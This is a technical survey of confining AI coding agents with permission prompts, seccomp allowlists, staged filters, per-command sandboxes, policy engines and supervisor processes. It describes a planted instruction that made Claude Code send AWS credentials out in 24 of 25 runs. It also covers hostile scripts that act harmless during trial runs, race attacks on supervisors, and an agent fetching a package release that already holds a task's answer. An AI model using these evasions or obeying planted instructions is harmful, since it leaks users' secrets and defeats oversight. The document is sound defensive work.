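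Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. These rules often covered an interpreter, such as all commands that start with `python`, which in effect approves anything because the agent writes the Python. In Claude Code, a rule that approves a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox without another request. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

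NVIDIA's red team considers this kind of standing approval, "allow once, run many", inadequate and recommends asking the user each time an action would break the sandbox's limits. A user who has read one `python build.py` command knows what it will do that time, but the agent can change `build.py` before the next run. NVIDIA's advice is sound on that point, but it produces more of the requests that people learn to approve without reading.

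Approval can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and its settings file contained a hook. Claude Code ran the hook during startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading a project's settings.

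In other cases, someone deceives the user. During an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee what looked like a routine request to run a prompt. The prompt's set-up steps included an instruction to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside address. The employee started Claude Code with the prompt, and when Anthropic repeated it 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Asking the user for approval is weak protection here, because the user has already requested the whole task. Blocking either the read or the upload would have kept the credentials from leaking, regardless of who gave the instruction.

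NVIDIA therefore wants approval to be a rarely used fallback. Alongside its organisation-wide blocklist and its ban on configuration changes, it suggests letting the agent work freely inside the project and granting specific exceptions for known needs, such as reading one SSH key for GitLab. Users decide everything else case by case. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement for the company's own network access. Codex can reach expected sites, is blocked from some others, and triggers a request for approval when it tries to reach an unfamiliar one.

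## Deriving an allowlist from a program or from its runs

A launcher can fit the profile to a single program instead of using one profile for every task. Static analysis reads the program's machine code and allows every system call the code could make. This tends to allow calls the program doesn't need, because some of that code never runs in practice. Dynamic tracing runs the program and allows the calls it makes, but it tends to miss calls the program needs, because trial runs rarely reach all of the code. Researchers developed both methods for finished software such as web servers and databases, and only part of each applies to code that a model has just written.

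### From machine code to a list of calls

On x86-64, a program enters the kernel with an instruction named `syscall`, after putting the number of the call it wants in a processor register called `rax`. A static tool has to find these instructions and work out which numbers the register could hold. Here is an invented program with five functions, in simplified machine code:

```
main:   call load
        call table[mode]        mode comes from a settings file
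load:   rax = 257;  syscall     openat
save:   rax = 1;    syscall     write
send:   rax = 41;   syscall     socket
debug:  rax = 101;  syscall     ptrace
table:  save, send
```

The tool first disassembles the program, turning its machine code back into readable instructions, and finds where each function begins. It does the same for every shared library the program loads, including the C library. Then it builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. The first instruction in `main` refers to `load`, so the tool links the two functions and finds `openat`. Nothing leads to `debug`, the function that uses `ptrace`, so `ptrace` stays off the allowlist.

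The second instruction in `main` is an indirect call, which takes a function's address from a table while the program runs. The choice of function depends on a settings file the tool can't see, so the tool has to assume that either function could run. Even if this user's settings always select `save`, the allowlist will contain `socket`, and an attacker who hijacks the program could open a network connection. Real programs have many such calls. *Hybrid Seccomp Profiling with LLM Assistance for Container Security*, a 2026 conference poster by Ahn, Kim and colleagues, counts 608 indirect call sites in glibc alone.

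Tools differ in how they narrow down the possible targets. *sysfilter* (DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues) starts by treating every function whose address the program stores anywhere as a possible target, then drops functions whose addresses appear only in unreachable code. The compiler-based version of Chestnut, described in *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020), has access to the source code, so it keeps only functions whose argument and return types match the call. *B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024) begins at the program's entry point and adds a function only after reaching code that loads its address, repeating this until it finds no new functions. None of these methods could rule out `send` in the example, because the program does use the table.

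The last step is to recover the call numbers. Usually the program sets the number just before the `syscall` instruction, so the tool only has to look back a little way. This doesn't work for a wrapper, a function that receives the number as an argument and makes the corresponding call. The C library contains one, and Go programs use them too. A tool that starts from the `syscall` instruction inside a wrapper may find no number at all, or every number that any caller could pass. B-Side detects wrappers and starts from the places that call them. It uses symbolic execution, which works through instructions with symbols in place of unknown values, to follow a number even when the program stores it in memory.

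The tool then merges all the numbers it has found and turns them into a seccomp filter.

### How narrow and how reliable the lists are

The table gives each team's results for its own tool.

| Tool | Programs analysed | Calls allowed | Missing calls found in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| sysfilter | 30,398 from Debian | Median 90 of 347 | None in about 38,500 tests of 411 programs |
| Chestnut, version for compiled files | 18 widely used applications | Average 61 of 349 | Up to 13 in one program (SQLite) |
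| B-Side | 557 from Debian | Average 43 | None in the test suites of several popular applications |

These lists are far shorter than Docker's default, which allows about 300 calls. They can't get much shorter for ordinary programs, because start-up alone takes dozens of calls. DeMarinis and colleagues report a list of 40 calls even for `/bin/false`, which only reports failure. Their tool failed on about a tenth of the 33,829 Debian programs they gave it.

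A shorter allowlist protects against some kernel flaws better than others. For each of 23 known flaws, the sysfilter team measured the share of Debian programs that could still make the relevant calls under their own filters. The share was 0.4% for two flaws involving `ptrace` and 63% for one involving `socket`, which far more programs use.

Canella and colleagues estimated the excess by running test suites and recording which of the allowed calls the programs used. SQLite used 72 of 102, but mutool, a program for handling PDF files, used only 15 of 69. Some of the unused calls may belong to code the tests didn't reach, so the true excess could be smaller. In 14 of the 18 applications, Chestnut's version for compiled files still blocked the calls that start another program.

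Most of Chestnut's missing calls came from cases the prototype didn't handle. But `git diff` and `git log` failed for the more basic reason that they start other programs, which inherit Git's filter and need calls that Git itself doesn't. The team had to trace these commands and add the calls. Coding agents run arbitrary external programs all the time, but sysfilter's developers, who found no missing calls, left out tests that do this, such as Vim scripts containing shell commands.

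A derived allowlist can keep working for months if the software does not change. Canella and colleagues ran a public website for six months on an Nginx server with a filter generated by Chestnut's compiler version. The server handled around 100,000 requests without making a blocked call.

Comparisons between the tools are less settled. Thévenon and colleagues ran all three on their 557 Debian programs and got averages of 43 calls for B-Side, 95 for sysfilter and 271 for Chestnut. Chestnut's average was more than four times what its own team reported for 18 applications. Thévenon and colleagues criticise Chestnut for looking back only 30 instructions for a call number and for recognising only glibc's wrapper, so its results probably depend heavily on which programs are tested.

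A list might be short only because calls are missing, so Thévenon and colleagues also computed an F1 score on a set of popular applications. This score combines the share of listed calls that a program used with the share of used calls that were on the list. It gives missing and excess calls equal weight, and a perfect score is 1. B-Side scored 0.81, and the other two scored 0.31 and 0.53. Thévenon and colleagues don't claim that B-Side finds every call, and they think no existing tool for compiled files can guarantee that.

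Analysis takes seconds to minutes, a small burden for a server that runs for months. sysfilter took a median of 30 seconds per program and finished 90% of programs within 200 seconds. Chestnut needed 2 to 10 seconds for small command-line utilities and about 11 minutes for the video tool FFmpeg and its libraries. Chestnut's times exclude analysing the C library, which takes another 45 seconds but only has to happen once. B-Side also stores its results for each library, but symbolic execution can run out of memory or never finish, and its developers accept that it will time out on some programs.

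### Recording the calls a program makes

Tracing avoids the problem of indirect calls because it records what the program does when it runs. A developer runs the program under strace and allows the system calls that appear in the trace. The resulting list is short, but it omits calls that occur only on paths the program didn't take. Even established test suites leave many paths unexecuted. Canella and colleagues found that FFmpeg's suite executes only 59% of the program's lines.

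Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, watched seven developers who had used seccomp before build filters by hand. The developers had an hour to confine a 115-line C program that periodically checks whether a port on a remote server is open, logs the result, and renames the log once it exceeds a certain size. Afterwards they filled in a usability questionnaire and sketched the sandbox they would like to have.

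Six of the seven participants produced a working filter. No two filters were the same, and they allowed between 9 and 27 calls. Two participants allowed everything that strace printed, including calls the program needs only while starting. Their filters therefore allowed 15 calls the program didn't need, including one that starts other programs. Two participants forgot `exit_group`, which the program calls when something goes wrong. Only one participant restricted any call's arguments.

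One of the developers made several of these mistakes while using ChatGPT. He pasted in strace's output and asked for a filter. The first version allowed every call by default, which he noticed and corrected. The next version didn't allow `rename`, because the log had stayed too small during the trace for the program to call it, so the filter stopped the program after a few rounds. He worked out what was missing after the researchers gave him a hint. He trusted his final filter, which allowed 26 calls, including the one that starts other programs. He took longer than anyone else who finished.

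Alhindi and Hallett stress that seven people are too few to generalise from. Still, the participants were experienced developers working on a short program with no hidden behaviour, while an agent's output is often long and unfamiliar to the person running it. Some participants wanted to grant broader permissions, such as file access, instead of picking individual system calls.

The system calls a program makes can also depend on how someone deploys and uses it. Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, give examples from the database Redis. If the user starts the Redis container with Docker's `--init` option, it needs two extra calls, and a filter without them stops it at start-up. Ordinary reading and writing adds three more calls, including `fsync`, which makes sure that data has reached the disk. Bulk writes add another three. A filter based on a trace of Redis while idle would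 fail as soon as someone used the database.

BEACON runs a container repeatedly with different Docker options and workloads and merges the recordings. Across 15 container images, varying the options revealed 11% more system calls and varying the workload revealed 22% more. The number of combinations grows quickly, so BEACON uses shortcuts to avoid trying them all. Even so, in an example from Kang and colleagues, testing ten setups for five minutes each takes 50 minutes. Extra runs also can't show that every call has been found. BEACON lets operators score how dangerous and how useful each call is, so they can leave out a risky call that appears only in rare setups.

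### Tests written by language models

Two posters from 2026 report preliminary work on using language models to write the tests that drive the tracing. One is *AI-assisted sandboxing container policy generation*, by Vo and Liljestrand of the Helsinki System Security Lab, which does research for Huawei. Their system gives a model the program's official documentation. The model lists the program's features, invents scenarios for each one, including errors and heavy loads, and turns the scenarios into test scripts. The system checks that each script runs and allows up to three attempts to repair it. It then runs the working scripts under strace and builds a filter from the recorded calls and a risk rating for each.

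| Program | Tests | Calls allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 439 | 155 | 24 of 25 |
| Elasticsearch | 351 | 138 | 24 of 25 |
| Memcached | 489 | 63 | 20 of 20 |

The attack figures mean little without evidence that the programs still work, because a filter that blocked every call would also stop every attack. Vo and Liljestrand plan to run 20% of the tests under the finished filter and measure any slowdown, but they have not yet reported results for either. If the calls made in those tests were also used to build the filter, passing them would be little evidence that the programs work on untested paths.

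Ahn and colleagues add questions from the programming site Stack Overflow to the documentation, because users ask about odd setups and mistakes that manuals leave out. Their model wrote from 5,179 tests for Memcached to 114,718 for PostgreSQL. Tracing five programs gave lists of 48 to 93 calls. The lists from Chestnut, a static tool, lacked 6 to 15 of these calls per program, and those from Confine, a static tool for containers, lacked one or two. The Confine results are better evidence that static lists can have gaps, because the team traced whole containers, whereas Chestnut had analysed programs on their own.

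The two teams got different totals for the same programs. PostgreSQL has 155 calls in the Helsinki list and 93 in the other, and Memcached has 63 and 48. The team with far more tests got the shorter lists, so the number of tests can't explain the gap. One team may have recorded more of the container's start-up, or the teams may have used different versions.

For versions of the programs built with musl, a smaller C library, Ahn and colleagues also compared their traces with a reference list, which they made by working out the targets of indirect calls by hand. The list for Memcached has 81 system calls, of which the tests triggered only 44. The other 37 may be calls that the tests missed, or calls that the program could make in theory but never does. Nobody has a list known to be correct, so every accuracy figure in this field is provisional.

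### Combining a static list with checks during the run

One response is to allow every call that static analysis finds or that appears in the program's runs, and to watch the doubtful calls more closely. Ahn and colleagues plan to count the calls that only static analysis found and raise an alarm if a program makes them too often. They accept a somewhat wider filter because they consider a crashed service worse.

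*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter approach with a tool called sysverify, which first appeared in a journal in 2022. The tool puts the full static list into a seccomp filter and marks some calls as doubtful because the program reaches them through an indirect call or rarely makes them. When the program makes a doubtful call, code in the kernel inspects the program's stack, which records the functions currently running. If the route to the call doesn't appear in the call graph, the kernel refuses the call.

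In the invented program above, `socket` would stay on the list, but an attacker could use it only by going through `main` and `send`. Zhan and colleagues report that sysverify protects each program from about 71 known kernel flaws on average, with little slowdown. The method needs the source code of the libraries, which is easy to get for most Linux software. It also assumes that the program's author is honest and that an attacker hijacks the program later. If the author is hostile, the harmful call is on a normal path through the program, so the check allows it.

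### Why an interpreter's list doesn't fit its scripts

The developers of these tools mostly leave interpreters out. DeMarinis and colleagues write that sysfilter is "not geared towards" programs that run arbitrary scripts. Thévenon and colleagues exclude Python and Java's virtual machine because these need a very different approach. Kang and colleagues exclude container images for language runtimes such as Python because they don't think it feasible to narrow the images' access.

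Static analysis produces overly broad allowlists for Python scripts because the interpreter calls its built-in functions indirectly. The functions for deleting a file, starting a process or sending a signal sit in tables of addresses inside the interpreter. When a script runs `os.kill`, the interpreter looks up the name and calls the matching function through its address. A static tool can read the table, but it can't tell which entries a script will use, because the script is only data to the interpreter. The tool therefore has to assume that any entry could run, so even `print("hello world")` gets permission to send signals and start processes. The resulting allowlist reflects what the interpreter can do and is the same for every script.

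Modules widen the list further. Python loads many of them as separate libraries when a script imports them. A tool that ignores those libraries will break scripts that use them, while one that includes every installed library adds all their system calls to the list. Python's `ctypes` module also lets a script call C library functions by name, including the general wrapper for system calls, so a list that covered everything a script could do with `ctypes` would have to allow nearly every call the kernel offers. Runtimes that generate machine code at run time, as most JavaScript engines do, create another problem because that code doesn't exist when the analysis takes place.

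A tool could analyse the script instead of the interpreter, though none of the tools above does. It would start with the calls Python needs to start up and add those for each function the script uses, such as `socket` for a download. This would give a much tighter list for simple scripts. But it would miss calls, because Python code can look up a function by a name it builds at run time, and packages such as pandas contain compiled code that the tool would have to analyse separately.

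### Trial runs of code nobody has read

Tracing works for interpreted scripts because it records what each script does. But the script has to run before there is a filter to confine it, and it could delete the home directory during that run. Canella and colleagues intend their tracing step for a harmless environment under a developer's control, and Kang and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the container before they record it. Neither assumption holds for a script that a model has just written, possibly after reading an instruction planted by an attacker.

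A launcher can make the trial safer by running the script in a microVM with a copy of the project and no credentials. For many one-off scripts, though, this trial produces the result the user wanted, so there is no reason to run the script again with more access. If a second run is necessary, for example to change a real server, the trial may not reproduce the conditions that matter. A hostile script can also make only harmless calls during the trial and attack later. If it attacks during the trial and nobody notices, its harmful calls are added to the allowlist with the rest.

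A single trial also covers only one path through the program. Suppose a script starts a separate program only when it finds a compressed file. If the trial folder contains no compressed files, a filter built from that trial will stop the script the first time it finds one. More tests would help, but a script that runs once doesn't justify the several hundred tests that make sense for a database that will run for years.

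Tracing is more useful for commands that an agent repeats with little change, such as a code formatter. It works less well for a test runner, even though the command is always the same, because the tests execute whatever code the agent has just written.

### Compiled programs and standard tools

When an agent writes a program in C, Rust or Go, a static tool can analyse the compiled file without the danger of a trial run, but thirty seconds of analysis is a long wait for a program that finishes in a fraction of a second. Analysis during compilation is quicker, since the agent has to compile the program anyway. Chestnut's compiler version added almost nothing to the build time of small utilities. Its worst case was Git, where build time rose 28%, from 65.5 to 84 seconds. However, the agent would have to use Chestnut's modified compiler, which handles only C. For Go, sysfilter usually won't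 work because it requires a file format that Go's compiler doesn't produce by default, but B-Side can recognise Go's system-call wrappers.

A larger problem is that these tools are designed for programs whose authors can be trusted. DeMarinis et al. and Canella et al. both assume that the program isn't malicious and that the attacker takes it over through a bug. If a generated program contains code that uploads an SSH key, the analysis will list `socket` and `connect` among the calls it needs, and the filter will allow them. An author who wants a wide filter only has to include the calls openly. Hiding them from the tool doesn't help, because the filter blocks any call the tool misses.

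For generated programs, the derived allowlist may be more useful as a warning than as a policy. A launcher could compare it with what the task should require and, for example, refuse to run a sorting program that can open internet connections. The launcher would need an independent statement of the task's needs, such as a policy that a language model writes from the task description.

Static analysis carries over best to programs that the agent runs but didn't write. Agents often use tools such as `grep` and `git`, which change only when someone updates them. An administrator can analyse each one in advance and store its filter, so the agent doesn't have to wait. Chestnut's list for one small version of `grep` has 34 calls and leaves out the ones that start other programs. If a malicious file exploited a bug in that `grep`, the attacker couldn't make `grep` launch a shell.

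Inheritance makes the stored filters harder to apply, because a shell that runs `grep` and then `git` must be allowed every call that either one needs. sysfilter can give a group of programs the union of their lists. It can also remove unneeded calls just before each new program starts, but the first program in the chain must still be allowed every call that the later ones need. sysfilter must also identify which programs may start, and DeMarinis and colleagues could determine the name of the program being started from the machine code in only about 30% of cases.

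*SysXCHG* (Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis, 2023) removes this restriction by replacing the filter when a new program starts, which standard seccomp can't do. In tests, it slowed a set of real-world programs by at most 1.71%. On an ordinary kernel, a launcher outside the filter can start simple commands itself and give each one its own stored filter. Tools that start other programs, such as `git` and `make`, still need a filter wide enough for everything they launch.

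## Filters that tighten between stages of a run

The system calls a program needs can change while it runs. A web server starts by reading its settings, opening the port it will listen on and creating worker processes. It then spends weeks answering requests, some of which may come from attackers. A single filter for the whole run has to permit the start-up calls throughout, so an attacker who hijacks a worker can use them too. To prevent this, the server can install a second, narrower seccomp filter once start-up is over.

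### Finding the transition in a server

Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues applied this idea to six servers in *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (2020). Someone familiar with the server identifies the function where serving begins, such as `child_main` in Apache. Their tool then analyses the source code and lists the system calls that the server can reach from that function.

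Indirect calls were the main difficulty. For one indirect call in Apache, standard analysis found 136 possible targets, of which only seven could run. The tool narrows the targets by argument type and reachable code, much as Chestnut and sysfilter do. Without this step, Apache's workers would have kept access to `execve`, the call that starts another program. The analysis took three minutes for Lighttpd and more than nine hours for Bind, a DNS server.

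*SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for source code and for a person to choose the function. Servers handle requests in a loop, so the tool finds all the loops in the machine code. It then runs the server with a simple workload and times each outermost loop. It treats the loop where a thread spends the most time as that thread's main loop and inserts the filter just before it.

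The table shows how many system calls each tool allows before and after the transition.

| Server | Temporal specialization | SysPart |
|---|---|---|
| Apache | 94 → 79 | 92 → 92 |
| Bind | 99 → 85 | 112 → 103 |
| Lighttpd | 95 → 76 | 95 → 93 |
| Memcached | 99 → 84 | 98 → 85 |
| Nginx | 104 → 97 | 108 → 104 |
| Redis | 90 → 82 | 92 → 85 |

SysPart removes fewer system calls mainly because indirect calls are harder to resolve without source code. But some of the earlier tool's shorter lists left out system calls that servers need. Rajagopalan and colleagues found 11 faults in that tool, several of which could cause such omissions, and confirmed them with its developers. Choosing the function by hand had also caused an error in Bind. When the chosen function returns, Bind's clean-up code makes a system call that the filter blocks, and the server stops abruptly.

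A person may also overlook some of a server's threads. Memcached has several kinds of worker thread, and SysPart found six loops besides the main one. If one of those threads keeps the wide filter, an attacker who controls a restricted thread can corrupt that thread's data and make it issue the system call that the restricted thread cannot.

Which calls a filter removes matters more than how many. With a single filter for the whole run, Nginx and Apache had to keep `execve`, but Ghavamnia and colleagues could remove it once serving began. They also compared the filters with the calls used in 1,726 variants of shellcode, the short programs that attackers inject into a hijacked process. Depending on the server, single filters would have stopped 53 to 72% of the variants, and filters tightened once serving began would have stopped 72 to 85%. An attacker who can't use `execve` may still be able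 to write a file into the folder of scheduled jobs and have the system run it.

### Changing filters from outside the program

Both of these tools require changes to the program's source or compiled file, because the program installs its own second filter. Rossi and colleagues' SysComb leaves the program unchanged. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. The developer names the functions that mark a change of state. When a thread reaches one of them, an eBPF program records the thread's new state. Another eBPF program checks each system call against the list for that state, so two threads in one process can have different filters.

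SysComb can build these lists by tracing the program, with the usual risk of missing calls. During tracing, it also records each transition between states, and it later blocks any others. Without this check, an attacker could jump to a function that activates a filter that allows more calls.

The developer can choose between two modes. In the seccomp-like mode, permissions can only shrink, so each state's list must include the calls that later states need. In the least-privilege mode, each state's list includes only the calls that state needs, so the list can grow when the state changes.

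Rossi and colleagues divided the work of nine servers and databases into start-up, listening, serving and clean-up stages. During serving, the list of allowed system calls was about 21% shorter than a single filter's list in the seccomp-like mode and 22% shorter in the least-privilege mode. At start-up, it was no shorter in the seccomp-like mode but 35% shorter in the least-privilege mode. For 17 of 45 known kernel flaws, the serving filter protected more of the nine programs than a single filter did. Of 535 shellcodes tested, it also stopped an average of 98 more per program.

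SysComb added more overhead than seccomp in some of the team's own tests, although the team describes the two as comparable. When SysComb was set to refuse forbidden calls, a `getpid` call took 487 nanoseconds, more than twice as long as under seccomp. In the same setting, 90th-percentile response times were between 1% (PostgreSQL) and 14% (Nginx) higher than with no filter, whereas seccomp alone had barely slowed Nginx.

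Unlike seccomp, SysComb needs administrator rights to load its eBPF programs, though it drops them before the application starts. It requires Linux 6.6 or later. SysComb can't directly follow the stages of a Python script, because it attaches to functions in compiled programs. It would have to be attached to the right functions inside the interpreter, which requires detailed knowledge of the interpreter's internals. For an agent, changing the policy between commands is easier.

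### Installing packages, then running tests

Suppose an agent is working on a JavaScript project and runs `npm install` followed by `npm test`. The two commands could have these permissions:

| Resource | `npm install` | `npm test` |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Package registry only | None |
| Package folder, `node_modules` | Read and write | Read |
| Package list, `package.json` and its lock file | Read and write | Read |
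| Source code | None | Read |
| Private temporary folder | Read and write | Read and write |

Installation scripts run while the network is available, so the install step shouldn't be able to read the source code or any secrets. During the tests, code from a hostile package can read the source but can't send it anywhere or alter the packages that later commands will load.

*CodeAlchemy* (2026), a paper on rewriting code at scale, describes a system that separates setup from execution when running millions of code files. During setup, a Bubblewrap sandbox can reach package registries through a proxy with an allowlist. The system then kills every setup process, because a background process started by an installation script could otherwise keep its network access, and runs the code in a new network namespace with no connections.

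The cloud version of Codex also has two phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, setup can use the network to install dependencies, and the agent then works offline by default. If the agent later needs another package, it can't download it unless the user has enabled internet access for the agent's phase.

### Three ways to change permissions

A shell could run `npm install`, add a filter that blocks internet sockets and a Landlock ruleset that makes `node_modules` read-only, and then start the tests. This is quick and keeps the shell's variables and working directory. But open connections keep working, and background processes started by the installer stay under the wider policy. The shell must also run only trusted code before it tightens its permissions, because hostile code could skip that step.

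Alternatively, a launcher outside the sandbox can start each command in a fresh sandbox and delete the sandbox when the command ends. Project files remain, but variables set by one command are lost before the next, and a development server can't keep running between commands. The launcher also has to choose a policy for each command. If the agent sends `npm install && npm test` as one line, the launcher must split it or give both parts the same permissions.

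In a pipeline, the launcher confines each step separately and passes data from one to the next. One step could download packages without seeing the project, another could unpack them and run their installation scripts offline, and a third could run the tests. Sandlock supports such pipelines. Pipelines suit work whose steps are known in advance, but a coding agent often chooses its next step after reading the output of the last one.

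| | Tightening one process | Fresh sandbox per command | Pipeline of confined steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the policy | The process itself | The launcher, before each command | The launcher, for each planned step |
| Can a later step have wider access? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What carries over | Memory, open files and connections | Files in shared folders | Data passed between steps |
| Main difficulty | Leftover access | Matching policies to commands | Knowing the steps in advance |

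### When the agent has to install again

An agent may install packages, run the tests, and find that they fail because another package is missing. It then installs that package and runs the tests again. If the shell dropped network access before the first test run, it can't run the second install.

For a one-way scheme to work, each stage must keep every permission that a later stage will need. If stage *i* of *k* needs the permissions N<sub>i</sub>, the smallest policy that works for it is:

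P<sub>i</sub> = N<sub>i</sub> ∪ N<sub>i+1</sub> ∪ … ∪ N<sub>k</sub>

In this sequence, only the last test can run without the installer's permissions. Because the last test isn't identified in advance, the agent can never drop those permissions in practice.

SysComb's seccomp-like mode has the same problem because it gives two states the combined list if a program can move back and forth between them. Its least-privilege mode could restore network access for the second install, but the change from testing to installing would then be permitted, and hostile code in a test might be able to trigger it.

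Fresh sandboxes solve this because the launcher never gives up its permissions. It can start the second install with access to the registry and the second test without it, and the test code can't change that choice. Starting four sandboxes takes 0.12 seconds, based on the 30 milliseconds each that Wang and Zheng report for Bubblewrap.

A launcher can also keep one sandbox running and change the rules in a proxy outside it. The system in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, does this when it switches from setup to the agent's work. Before the agent's first command, it applies the new network policy and closes every connection opened under the old one. Because the proxy is outside the sandbox, the system can widen access again later, for example for grading. Any process still running in the sandbox would also get that access, which is a risk if the agent has just run untrusted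 tests.

Some systems make installing packages less risky. The one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) can redirect package requests to internal mirrors or chosen snapshots of a registry, so an agent can install packages without contacting the public registry. *Avalon-M1* warns that a registry can also contain the answer to a task. For instance, an agent asked to fix a bug in a package might download a release that already contains the fix. Using a snapshot from before that release would prevent this.

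Even with fresh sandboxes, data can leak through shared files. If a test can write a secret to a file that the next install can read, a hostile installation script can send the secret out. The permissions in the example prevent this, because `npm test` can't write to anything that `npm install` can read. The agent's editing tool is another route, since it must be able to change `package.json`. A hijacked agent could copy a secret into that file or add an installation script to it.

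### Rules that depend on earlier events

Sometimes what an agent should be allowed to do depends on what it has already done or read. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The agent can't know the right recipient and amount until it has read the list of transactions. In Sapien's notation, a policy for this task could be:

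```
list_transactions@past .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender),
           amount=PREDICATE(matches_payment))
```

The dot means "then", and `@past` saves the result of the first tool call. The two predicates are short Python functions that compare the proposed recipient and amount with the saved transactions. The agent can send money only once, and only after it has read the list of transactions. A one-way filter couldn't grant that permission partway through.

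The notation extends regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text. A policy can let the agent choose between tool calls, repeat them or interleave two separate sequences. Part of the policy can stay blank until the agent has read a source the user named, such as a to-do list. A policy can also include a narrow yes-or-no question for a language model to answer, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document.

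Sapien runs in the harness, the software that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. It compares each proposed call with the policy and the calls made so far. If the earlier calls fit the policy in more than one way, Sapien tracks every possibility and drops those that later calls rule out. When it refuses a call, it sends the agent the condition that failed.

The team tested Sapien on two sets of agent tasks. AgentDojo has short tasks in areas such as banking and travel, while Toolathlon has longer ones that use real applications. They compared Sapien with an allowlist that names the tools an agent may use for each task. To test security, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and could fool every yes-or-no check. They then looked for any permitted sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

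| Benchmark | Attacks considered | Ruled out by tool allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32% | 65% |

The allowlist did worse on Toolathlon because the team wrote attacks that used the tools each task needed. Most attacks that Sapien missed put harmful content into a permitted message or file. A rule can require that an email goes to Alice, but ordinary code can't check whether the email's text is honest.

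Sapien rarely stopped agents from finishing their work. Depending on the model, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents with no policy. On Toolathlon's 108 tasks, the success rate was within 4% of the rate without a policy. The main drawback was the added time, mostly from having a language model write each policy. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without.

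These results don't show how well Sapien would control generated code. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that checking arguments isn't enough for a tool that runs any Python program it receives. In the Toolathlon tests, they blocked the Python tool for all agents and required Sapien's policies to restrict which terminal commands could run.

A coding agent would therefore still need an operating-system sandbox around each command. The harness could decide whether `npm test` may run next, while the sandbox would limit what the test code does. Because the harness receives `npm test` as a single tool call, it couldn't enforce a rule such as "no network access after a command has read `.env`" unless something closer to the kernel reported which files the command opened.

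## Deciding on calls at run time through a supervisor process

A seccomp filter can't read the network address in a `connect` call, so it can't let a script reach a package server while blocking other sites. Other decisions depend on what the script has already done, so they can't be made before it runs. A sandbox can pass such calls to a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox. The script waits while the supervisor examines the call and decides how to handle it.

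### Janus and Systrace

The use of a supervisor process to decide on system calls is older than seccomp. In the mid-1990s, web browsers passed downloaded documents to separate programs, such as a PostScript viewer, and a hostile document could make the viewer read or change the user's files. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) presented Janus, a sandbox that confined these programs without modifying them or the kernel.

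Janus used a debugging feature of the Solaris operating system that pauses a process whenever it makes any of a chosen set of system calls. Janus ran as a separate process, which checked the call and its arguments, then allowed it or made it fail. It refused any call that no rule allowed. To save time, it checked `open` but didn't pause programs at `read` or `write`, which work only on files and connections that are already open. Goldberg and colleagues tested it on nine films and seven PostScript documents and found no significant slowdown.

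Solaris could report a refused call only as an interrupted one, so some programs retried it endlessly. Janus therefore killed a program after refusing the same call 100 times in a row.

The later version of Janus and a similar tool, Niels Provos's Systrace, intercepted calls with a small amount of kernel code but still left decisions to a separate process.

### How hostile code gets past a supervisor

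In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) listed the mistakes he and his colleagues made while building Janus. One was the check-then-use race, which is also why seccomp filters can't read paths. The supervisor reads the path from the script's memory and approves it, and the kernel then reads it again to carry out the call. Only the calling thread is waiting, so another thread can replace the path between the two reads.

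The file a path refers to can also change while the path stays the same. A script can ask to open a symbolic link to a permitted file, then redirect the link after the supervisor approves the request. A relative path such as `../../notes` leads somewhere else if another process moves the directory it starts from.

*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) demonstrated these race attacks against Systrace and two other tools.

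Garfinkel also describes failures unrelated to timing. Janus kept its own record of which sockets used TCP and which used UDP. A program could use `dup2` to replace a TCP socket with a UDP one, and Janus would then apply the wrong rule. Experienced Unix programmers had written that code, and nobody noticed the flaw for several years. Garfinkel advises getting such facts from the kernel instead of keeping a second copy.

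Another mistake is to overlook indirect routes. Suppose one sandboxed process can read private data but has no network access, and another has network access but can't read the data. If both can use the same local socket, the first can pass an open file to the second, which can then send out the contents. Neither process has to make a call that its own policy forbids, so the supervisor won't stop the leak unless it also checks what passes through local sockets.

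Janus prevented a program from changing a call's arguments after the supervisor checks them by copying the arguments into kernel memory and having the kernel use that copy. Garfinkel also suggests a proxy, a trusted process that opens the file itself and passes the result to the sandboxed program. Janus still didn't support multithreaded programs, which would exclude much of the software that coding agents run today.

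### How Linux forwards a call

Since version 5.0, Linux has had a built-in way to consult a supervisor, called user notification. Suppose a script may connect only to a package server at 192.0.2.10. Following the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the launcher and the kernel would handle a connection like this:

1. Before the script starts, its process installs a seccomp filter that returns the "forward" action for `connect`. The kernel returns a file descriptor for receiving notifications, and the process passes it to the supervisor.
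2. The script calls `connect`. The filter returns "forward", and the kernel puts the calling thread to sleep without carrying out the call.
3. The supervisor receives the call number, the arguments, the thread's ID and a cookie, a number that identifies this notification. One argument says where in the script's memory the network address is, so the supervisor reads it from there.
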